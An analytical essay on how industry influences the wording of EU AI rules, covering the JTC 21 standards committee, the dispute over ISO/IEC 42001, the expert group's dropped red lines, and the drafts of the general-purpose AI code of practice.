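4. The national bodies open each draft to public comment, a stage known as the enquiry.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
6. The Commission checks whether the standard covers what the law requires and what the request asked for.
7. If it is satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws.

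Only the last step gives the standard legal effect. After that, a provider that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat its product as meeting the corresponding parts of the Act unless someone shows otherwise. An annex lists which clause of the standard corresponds to which article of the Act. The European Parliament and the member states can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

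Suppose two firms sell exam-marking software. One follows the cited standard on training data, and the other uses its own method. If an inspector doubts the first firm's data, she has to show that the firm departed from the standard or that the standard falls short of the Act. The second firm has to convince her that its method is good enough. Most firms will prefer the first position, so a voluntary standard can become the rule that nearly all of them follow. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own products, so the standard may be the only detailed text that anyone checks them against.

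Recommendations do not help a company that wants legal certainty, because the presumption of conformity covers only requirements. Such a company therefore needs some clauses worded with "shall", and would naturally like them to be easy to meet.

The Commission has some means of preventing that. Its checklist says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests should be reproducible, and that its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

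Even a clear requirement may not achieve its purpose. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to regulate a process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gave the example of biased data. A standard might list steps for finding and reducing bias, and a company could follow them all, comply with the law and still sell a system that discriminates.

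### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom other LinkedIn users named and a few from sources such as conference pages, and found 143 in total.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
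| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European firms had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The second count comes from the committee. In March 2025 its task group on inclusiveness, chaired by a trade union representative, sent experts a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

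Both counts could be right, even about the same people, because consultants could be classed as either independent or industry. If all 143 people counted by Corporate Europe Observatory had answered the questionnaire, and all 24 consultants had called themselves independent, 89 people (62%) would have fallen outside industry. If the consultants had counted as industry, 65 people (45%) would have. If at least seven consultants had called themselves independent, most of the group would have fallen outside industry. These figures assume that none of the 29 people in the last row work for companies. The Commission did not say how the questionnaire treated consultants or how many experts replied.

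A consultant's independence is also hard to judge, because consultants on the committee do not have to name their clients. Its members include several people each from Deloitte and Ernst & Young. One consultant may be a retired engineer who pays for his own travel and another may have a contract with a large software company, and neither method distinguishes them.

The methods also reach different people. Consultants use LinkedIn to find customers, so they have more reason than civil servants to mention the committee there. This is an obvious source of bias, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect one in who reports membership. The questionnaire may be biased in the other direction, because people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to answer a survey about it.

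Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. Even if all 143 people on the list belonged to the committee, at least 57 members were missing. Companies and consultancies would have made up 39% of a 200-member committee if all the missing members came from outside industry, and about 68% if they all came from industry. The list alone therefore does not show whether they held a majority. Euronews (2025) nevertheless reported civil society's 9% share of the list as its share of the whole committee.

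The Commission said in the January response that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a natural feature of technical work. Thirteen months later it cited the questionnaire for nearly the opposite conclusion. Both times it said it had no official figures. The Commission has access to the committee's online platform but cannot determine industry's share from it, because the platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. A Microsoft employee whom Ireland nominated is listed there as Irish.

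Only a few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, but these lists are better evidence because they do not depend on what people write on LinkedIn. They also matter more than the headcount at JTC 21, because the national bodies have the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French committee, with academics at 18% and civil society at 4%. It also found industry majorities on the British committee, where two of the 89 members came from civil society, and on the Dutch committee, where industry had 30 of the 52 members.

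### One company in several delegations

Each national body has a "mirror committee" that decides what the country's delegation will say at JTC 21 and how it will vote. A company with offices in several countries, such as Google, can join several of these committees, while a small German firm joins just the one at DIN. Interviewees suspected that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

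To judge consensus, a chair has to decide whether opposition is "sustained", and will take an objection from five countries more seriously than an objection from one. During meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. One expert, who asked for anonymity, described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have "the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen a company's expert from one country defend a comment by the same company's expert from another. If the committee displayed employers next to countries, the chair could count such people as one voice.

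According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, and in February 2024 the Irish body and Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting in the company's Dublin office. Amazon sponsored another plenary in Turin that November. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. Heads of delegation must present the position that their national committee agreed, but they have some freedom in how they present it, and an anonymous member said that "the real influence is in how you say things".

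A few people do much of the drafting. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty of its members follow the work and at most five write. Shrishak said that companies submit their internal policies as contributions and that those with existing policies can frame the discussion. But Corporate Europe Observatory did not publish any draft clause alongside a company policy, so nobody outside the committee can tell how often company wording ended up in the drafts.

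Civil society groups have some influence too. The EU accredits four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, and gives them an average of about €4.2 million a year in total for work on all kinds of standards. They have no vote, but the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference there.

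Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission cited this as evidence of balance. But compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms than on Microsoft, so a convenor from their organisation may limit large companies' influence without advocating strict rules.

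The Commission left ETSI, the third European standards organisation, out of its request to draft the standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the meaning of "risk"

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence of company influence than membership figures, because it concerns what a text contained and not just who could influence it. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, from assigning responsibilities to reviewing its own performance, and an organisation that meets the requirements can obtain a certificate.

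The international committee on AI, SC 42, produced ISO/IEC 42001. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited the standard and also became the editor for quality management at JTC 21, the European committee. An expert who sat on both committees and asked for anonymity described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use 42001 for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. Companies had a reason to want this, because one that already held the 42001 certificate would have had little left to do in Europe.

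Supporters of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 could also reasonably argue that a single standard for every market spares companies from doing the same paperwork twice. The European Files describes JTC 21's policy as adopting international standards where relevant, to keep European and international rules close together. Agreements between the European and international organisations give international standards priority if they meet European legal needs. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions from ISO or IEC. Proposing to adopt 42001 was therefore normal practice, and the proposal could have been made without a lobbying campaign.

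The objection was that 42001 did not meet European legal needs. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning those of the organisation that uses the standard. The effect can be good or bad, so a chance of extra profit is assessed together with a chance of loss. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 9 concerns harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

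These definitions can lead to opposite decisions, as in the hypothetical case of a supplier about to release a hiring tool that chooses which applicants get an interview. A test shows that the tool would wrongly reject 12% of suitable applicants over 50, compared with 4% of younger ones. About 2,000 suitable people over 50 will apply through it each year, so about 240 of them would lose an interview. Retraining the tool would cut the rate to 5%, or about 100 people a year, but it would cost €300,000 and delay the release, losing the supplier €500,000 in profit from early contracts.

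The supplier's lawyers estimate a 5% chance of a successful discrimination claim, which would cost €2 million, so the expected loss is €100,000. For simplicity, suppose that retraining would remove any risk of a claim.

| | Release now | Retrain first |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from early contracts | €500,000 | €0 |
| Cost of retraining | €0 | −€300,000 |
| Expected loss from a claim | −€100,000 | €0 |
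| Effect on the supplier's objectives | €400,000 | −€300,000 |
| Suitable applicants over 50 wrongly rejected each year | 240 | 100 |

Under the ISO definition of risk, a supplier whose objective is profit should release the tool now. Under the AI Act, the supplier's profit does not offset the harm. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Retraining is feasible, so the supplier has to retrain the tool first. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies inappropriately "balance off profit against human rights". Releasing the tool without retraining it would be that kind of trade-off.

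The two definitions can lead to the same decision. If the chance of a successful claim rose above 40%, the supplier would retrain the tool under either definition, because releasing it now would cost more. A company could also adopt fair treatment of applicants as one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its systems' possible consequences for individuals and for society, so a supplier that followed the standard would at least have to consider the rejected applicants. But the standard lets the supplier set its own criteria for how much risk to accept, whereas under the Act a regulator can disagree with the supplier's judgement.

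Hallensleben also criticised 42001 for dealing with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. A well-run organisation can still release a bad product. He said the standard and the Act "do not fit together very well".

JTC 21's members eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line, keep what fitted the Act and change the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory says the argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission said in January 2025 that 42001 treats risk as organisational risk, and in its 2026 reply it reported "foundational differences" over risk and the purpose of the management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 wrote a European standard for that article instead, and the draft, prEN 18286, went out for public enquiry at the end of October 2025.

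Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have softened the requirements relative to the law, according to a public authority with no stake in the standard's sales. This is stronger evidence than Ito's remark that the Partnership on AI watered things down, because anyone can compare the definitions in the law and the standard.

The evidence that companies caused the soft wording is more mixed. A Microsoft employee edited the standard, and one anonymous expert reports that large companies pushed for its adoption. But the AI companies inherited ISO's definition of risk, which is older than its AI committee, SC 42. ISO also uses a shared template for its management standards, including those on quality and the environment. The expert said that nobody on SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply a law, which suggests that the European members had not noticed the problem either. A record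 of which national committees voted to adopt 42001, and who sat on them, would help to separate company influence from habit.

The outcome also differed from the usual one in membership-funded bodies, because the Commission could refuse the standard the legal advantage that made it worth having. JTC 21 therefore had to write something closer to the Act. By contrast, no outsider can require the Frontier Model Forum to revise a text that says "where appropriate".

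The episode may not be over, because 42001 is one of several international standards that JTC 21 is considering. In its own progress chart, the committee rated more than a third of its planned standards as having high or very high similarity to ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory identified an editor for seven of those texts. Six of these editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. The Commission has said it will accept international standards that fit the Act, and that some fit partly because European experts helped write them.

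### "Requirements cost industry a lot of money"

The most direct claim about softened wording in Corporate Europe Observatory's report comes from the expert who sat on both committees. The expert said that "requirements cost industry a lot of money", and that because of lobbying by technology companies, international AI standards often remained recommendations and so contained too few requirements for Europe's purposes.

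If true, this would be the clearest case in AI of members turning "shall" into "should" to save money, but the evidence is one anonymous expert's account. The expert had a rare view of both committees, which makes the account worth taking seriously, but gave no clause, date or vote that a reader could check. Readers also cannot tell whether the expert had a stake in the European texts. In the closest statement on the record, Hallensleben said only that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to standards with enforceable requirements. He did not say that they had succeeded in weakening a draft.

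Standards may recommend rather than require for reasons other than company influence. An international standard has to work alongside many countries' laws, and recommendations are easier to fit to them than requirements. In 2023 there was also little agreement on how to test an AI system for bias, and committees often publish guidance first and requirements later. ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on managing AI risk, contains only guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, which companies reportedly wanted Europe to adopt, does contain requirements, but they apply to the organisation's procedures and let it set its own limits for the product. Counting uses of "shall" and "should" would have missed this weakness.

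Successive drafts, and the comments on them, would settle whether companies influenced the wording of the standards. If a clause changed from "shall" to "should" between drafts, the comments sent in between would show which national body asked for the change and its stated reason. National bodies have these comments, but the standards organisations' rules keep working documents inside the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory had interviews but no drafts.

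### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about the standard-setting process in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the complaint. In 2016, the court held in James Elliott Construction that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024, it held in Public.Resource.Org that an overriding public interest justified giving the public access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if the finished standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them.

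The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. It said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards, and that both are private bodies with their own rules. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, under which members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee needs their expertise.

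These are reasonable grounds for keeping companies on the committee and for protecting drafts that will later be sold. They are weaker grounds for hiding who employs the experts, since CEN and CENELEC don't sell that information. The Commission had also mentioned the protection of personal data, but the committee could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone. Instead, its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

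In a letter of 30 April 2026, headed *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work but wrote that important issues remained. She noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

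Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. The European Ombudsman's news item two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

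The Commission can fairly cite this decision and the 42001 case as support for its review. But the Ombudsman examined whether the Commission had done its job properly, and she did not rule on how much influence companies have over the drafts. Her jurisdiction covers EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and unless it acts on them, researchers will have to keep estimating the committee's membership from LinkedIn.

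Two critics, law professor Karen Yeung and consultant Patricia Shaw, want the Commission to take over part of the drafting, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would still write standards on product compatibility and basic health and safety. Where a provider's interests conflict with those of the people its product affects, the Commission would lead an open process and issue "common specifications", which the AI Act allows it to use in place of a missing or inadequate standard. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, similarly argues that companies can dominate standard-setting under the Act because consultation with other groups is not binding.

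The Commission said in its 2026 reply that it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A process led by officials would make it easier to see who had asked for what, but it would not necessarily be stricter, since companies lobby the Commission too.

### Faster drafting and later deadlines

The Commission had wanted the standards by August 2025, but JTC 21 missed that date, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups. A draft that won approval at the enquiry could be published without the formal vote.

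In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) cite a news headline that called this a "pause of consensus process". The Commission had been urging CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay. Hennessy and Mügge argue that the Commission has strong means of steering the standards bodies, but that using those means might damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole.

Shortening the process could either increase or reduce companies' influence. A company hoping to wear down the other participants has one fewer vote in which to do it, but consumer groups and trade unions, which have few staff, also have fewer chances to catch a bad clause. Members of the small group gain the most influence, because later debate starts from the first complete draft. It therefore matters more who employs them, but the confidentiality rules cover them too.

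Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suggested that large companies had caused delays on purpose, to keep the work at ISO. None offered proof, and delay also hurts companies, especially small ones, because without a standard each firm has to work out alone what the law requires. But the delay did benefit companies that were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems and gave the missing standards as a main reason. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved the amended law at the end of June.

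Under the new timetable, the duties for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028. Other parts are already in force. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

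The Commission also wants to replace the 2012 regulation that governs the EU standards system. Its October 2026 proposal would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). More seats for small companies would dilute the influence of the largest ones, but would not by themselves help consumers or workers. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

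When the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not yet cited any standards for the AI Act in the Official Journal. In late November the Ombudsman still referred to the organisations "tasked with developing" them. Until the Commission cites one, no provider can claim the presumption of conformity, and nobody can compare what companies do under a standard with what they did before.

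## Texts written for public authorities, for comparison

Companies supply many of the experts who write JTC 21's standards. The European Commission has also ordered two AI texts from people it chose itself, and no company paid dues to either project. If dues cause texts to be softened, both should have kept their firm clauses through to the final draft.

### The expert group's red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which was behind the EU's phrase "trustworthy AI". Its 52 members included the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. According to *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines for the group's ethics guidelines. They held workshops and proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification,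 and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger says that industry members then pressed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document, and it was removed.

A leak supports part of this account. Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, reported in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that an early leaked draft contained "Red Lines for the application of AI", a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". On 18 December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public comment. The equivalent section was called "Critical concerns raised by AI", and the members wrote that they had not agreed on how far the listed uses raised concerns.

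The largest change therefore came before the public saw any draft. Between December and the final text of April 2019, some wording became weaker and some stricter. In December, a person "always has to know" whether she is dealing with a machine, but in April people "should always know". On citizen scoring, the group added that scoring needs a clear justification and extended its warning from public authorities to private companies. It also moved the list of concerns from the first chapter to a closing section of examples, next to the benefits of AI.

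More than 500 people commented on the December draft, and the group then added a section on trade-offs between ethical principles. Its strictest rule, quoted in Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is that work on a system "should not proceed in that form" if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off. The group also wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. Metzinger's complaint that the document no longer contained anything non-negotiable is therefore overstated.

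He was right that the guidelines no longer forbade any particular use. If a city wanted to rate its residents by their behaviour and give the best-rated ones faster service, a red line against citizen scoring would forbid it. Under the April text, the city can weigh the benefits against the harm and decide for itself that the trade-off is acceptable. On the scale used for treaties, the guidelines dropped slightly in obligation and sharply in precision.

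### Who wanted the red lines gone

In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers in the group. Klöver and Fanta add the lobbying associations to the companies and reach 26 people, exactly half. Access Now, which had a member in the group, complained in *Laying down the law on AI* of a business majority with outsized influence. Industry had no majority on either count, but it did not need one because the group worked by consensus.

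Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. DigitalEurope is a Brussels lobbying association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. If Pachl is right, the person who did most to remove the term worked for a membership-funded body, although the group she sat in was not membership-funded.

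The main reply comes from Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission. In her view, no set of members could impose its opinions on the others because the group had to adopt its text by consensus. Any member could refuse to sign and publish a dissent, and none did, including Metzinger. She also writes that the most contested points often did not divide companies from everyone else. Her examples, which do not include red lines, are whether to include artificial general intelligence (a machine that could learn any intellectual task a person can) and whether to include a principle of doing good.

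Her point holds for the section on long-term risks, which shrank to little more than a footnote. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, both members of the group, had threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. Threats to leave evidently worked for academics as well as for companies. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Haggstrom, an outsider who had helped Metzinger with passages that were later cut, shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

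Even so, the consensus rule helped opponents of red lines more than supporters. A member who opposed a ban only had to withhold agreement to that clause, while a member who wanted the ban had to threaten to block the whole document. Metzinger did not think that was worthwhile. In a newspaper essay excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on their subject.

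Comparing the leaked draft with the published one gives good evidence that the wording was softened. The evidence about who caused the change comes from two members who argued against it and lost. Both spoke under their own names, unlike the expert who described the lobbying over international standards, but nobody has published minutes of the meetings where the change happened.

### The same group asks for a ban

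Eleven weeks after the guidelines, the same expert group published recommendations on policy and investment. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat in the group, summarised them in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Its list of highlights begins with a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals and includes a call to define red lines. In *European Union*, Access Now mostly criticised the recommendations because it thought the group cared too much about spreading AI quickly, but it applauded these proposals.

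The group had the same company members in June as in April, so its composition cannot explain the difference, but the intended audience may. The guidelines were voluntary steps for developers to take immediately, while the recommendations were for governments to legislate at some later date. A ban on mass scoring would mainly have restricted public authorities, so companies could accept it without giving up much.

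Much of Metzinger and Bergmann's list later became law in some form. The EU AI Act bans social scoring by public and private bodies, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It does not cover military systems, so it has no rules on autonomous weapons. Metzinger's definition of ethics-washing lists delay first. The voluntary guidelines did not prevent a binding law, but they may have delayed one slightly, because the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time.

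### Three measures in the code of practice

The AI Act also covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It states their developers' duties briefly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Euronews reported that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the code from September 2024, and that some 1,000 participants gave feedback. The experts were publicly named and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Companies could comment but had no vote.

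The drafters published three drafts before the final code of 10 July 2025, so readers can compare clauses across versions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, compares clauses in the second and third drafts. The table adds the final text.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
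|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Optional, unless the risk is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities | Not one of the four risks that developers must always assess, but they must search for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No measure |
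| Output that infringes copyright | A prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" | Proportionate technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of service |

All three measures became weaker in the third draft, published in March. The final code dropped one and partly restored the other two, so comparing only the second draft with the final text doesn't show how much those two had been weakened in between.

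The discrimination clause is the best-documented case of company influence on wording in this field. Google and Microsoft each sent confidential papers to EU member states asking for large-scale discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft then made it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the companies had used identical words. The investigators inferred that the two competitors had coordinated, though both could have copied a trade association's text. There is no named clause, written request or later change of this kind for the Partnership on AI's bail statement.

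The drafters may have had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple program that sorts job applications can also discriminate, so discrimination arguably does not fit the definition. But the definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, and an explanatory passage in the Act names harmful bias and discrimination as possible risks. The law permitted either reading, and the drafters moved to the one the companies preferred.

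Parliament's negotiators on the Act warned in a letter that the assessment of several systemic risks "has suddenly become entirely voluntary", according to De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*. Brando Benifei, one of those negotiators, met the Commission's AI Office in late March and told Fortune (2025) that he saw room for improvement. The final code makes developers consider fundamental rights again, but outsiders can't tell whether the letter influenced this change because the drafters finished the code behind closed doors.

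### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also argued that the process gave companies structural advantages. The Commission approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, and about half the companies invited were American. The other 350 or so organisations joined large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute or use a chat. Participants told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard that only minor changes were still possible.

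Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in protest at industry's influence. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had again given a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

The consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had business ties to the developers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is a think tank whose corporate members, including Apple, Google and Meta, pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year. So a body partly funded by its members had a role even in this process, although insiders described its work as organising meetings and summarising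 comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

The Commission did not answer the investigators' questions before they published. A spokesperson told Fortune that the Commission would reserve its position on the code until the final draft. Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The workshops also have a practical justification, because only developers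 know which tests they can run, but that does not explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

The American government and the Commission also wanted a softer draft, regardless of pressure from companies. The American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code in April 2025. The Commission wanted to cut regulation, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had promised in February that the code would create no "extra burden".

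### Who signed, and who enforces the code

Companies can choose whether to sign the code. One participant in the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the whole exercise would be "a joke" if the developers refused. Companies could therefore put pressure on the drafters by threatening not to sign, much as members of a body funded by their fees can threaten to resign, though the drafters stood to lose signatures rather than money.

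The day after the code was published, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Within a few weeks Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports, and so had Anthropic, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused, saying that the code went far beyond the Act. Its chief lobbyist had earlier demanded significant changes as a condition of signing, and the drafters had made several.

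A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the AI Act, while one that leaves the Frontier Model Forum is no longer subject to any commitments in the Forum's texts. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reports the Commission's view that signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they obey the law. The Commission and the member states approved the code as adequate in August 2025.

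The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the code, but it checks signatories mainly by looking at whether they follow the code, so that check does not cover clauses dropped during drafting.

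### Influence without dues

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied how companies influence AI policy in the United States. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts and recorded which channels of influence each mentioned.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
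| Advocacy | Lobby and argue for positions | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' deference to prestigious firms | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |

Companies can use any of these channels without a membership-funded body, and only academic capture depends mainly on who pays for the work. If the experts are right, companies can weaken a draft before anyone proposes wording for it, by influencing what policymakers regard as the problem. The experts worried most about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and rules that favour some goals too much over others.

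The counts measure how often people mentioned a channel, not how well it works. The sample is small, with seventeen experts chosen for their knowledge of the field, and people who study policy may notice agenda-setting more readily than a private call to a minister. The study also cannot show that any channel changed a particular clause. It is useful mainly as a list of other explanations to rule out before concluding that dues were the cause.

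A larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested one of these channels. The researchers collected 2,664 public comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to ten US federal agencies about 40 AI policy questions, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. One theory of capture predicts that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. If they do, their comments should contain the most evidence.

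Companies' comments cited fewer sources than those of any other kind of organisation. A company's comment of typical length cited about four, compared with between six and seven for a trade association, about nine for a campaign group and between nine and ten for a university. Companies mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Companies were no likelier than others to cite their own work, and self-citation was concentrated in 38 organisations of all kinds. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

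Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations they fund. Membership fees may therefore pay for a better-argued text, which isn't necessarily a softer one.

The study covers public comments sent to regulators, and it does not record what the comments asked for or whether a rule changed. A comment from Google with four citations can still have more influence than someone else's with ten. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on American rule-making, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. The lobbying papers on the EU code were confidential, so a study of public comments would have missed them. Influence may depend more on access to the people who write the text than on the evidence in public comments.

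### What published drafts and named authors change

Bans became concerns and duties became "reasonable efforts" even in texts that no company funded through dues, so wording can soften without dues, though dues may add to the softening. Companies could influence both European texts in other ways, through seats in the expert group and the choice of whether to sign the code. A better test would be a text written without companies' participation or any need for their agreement.

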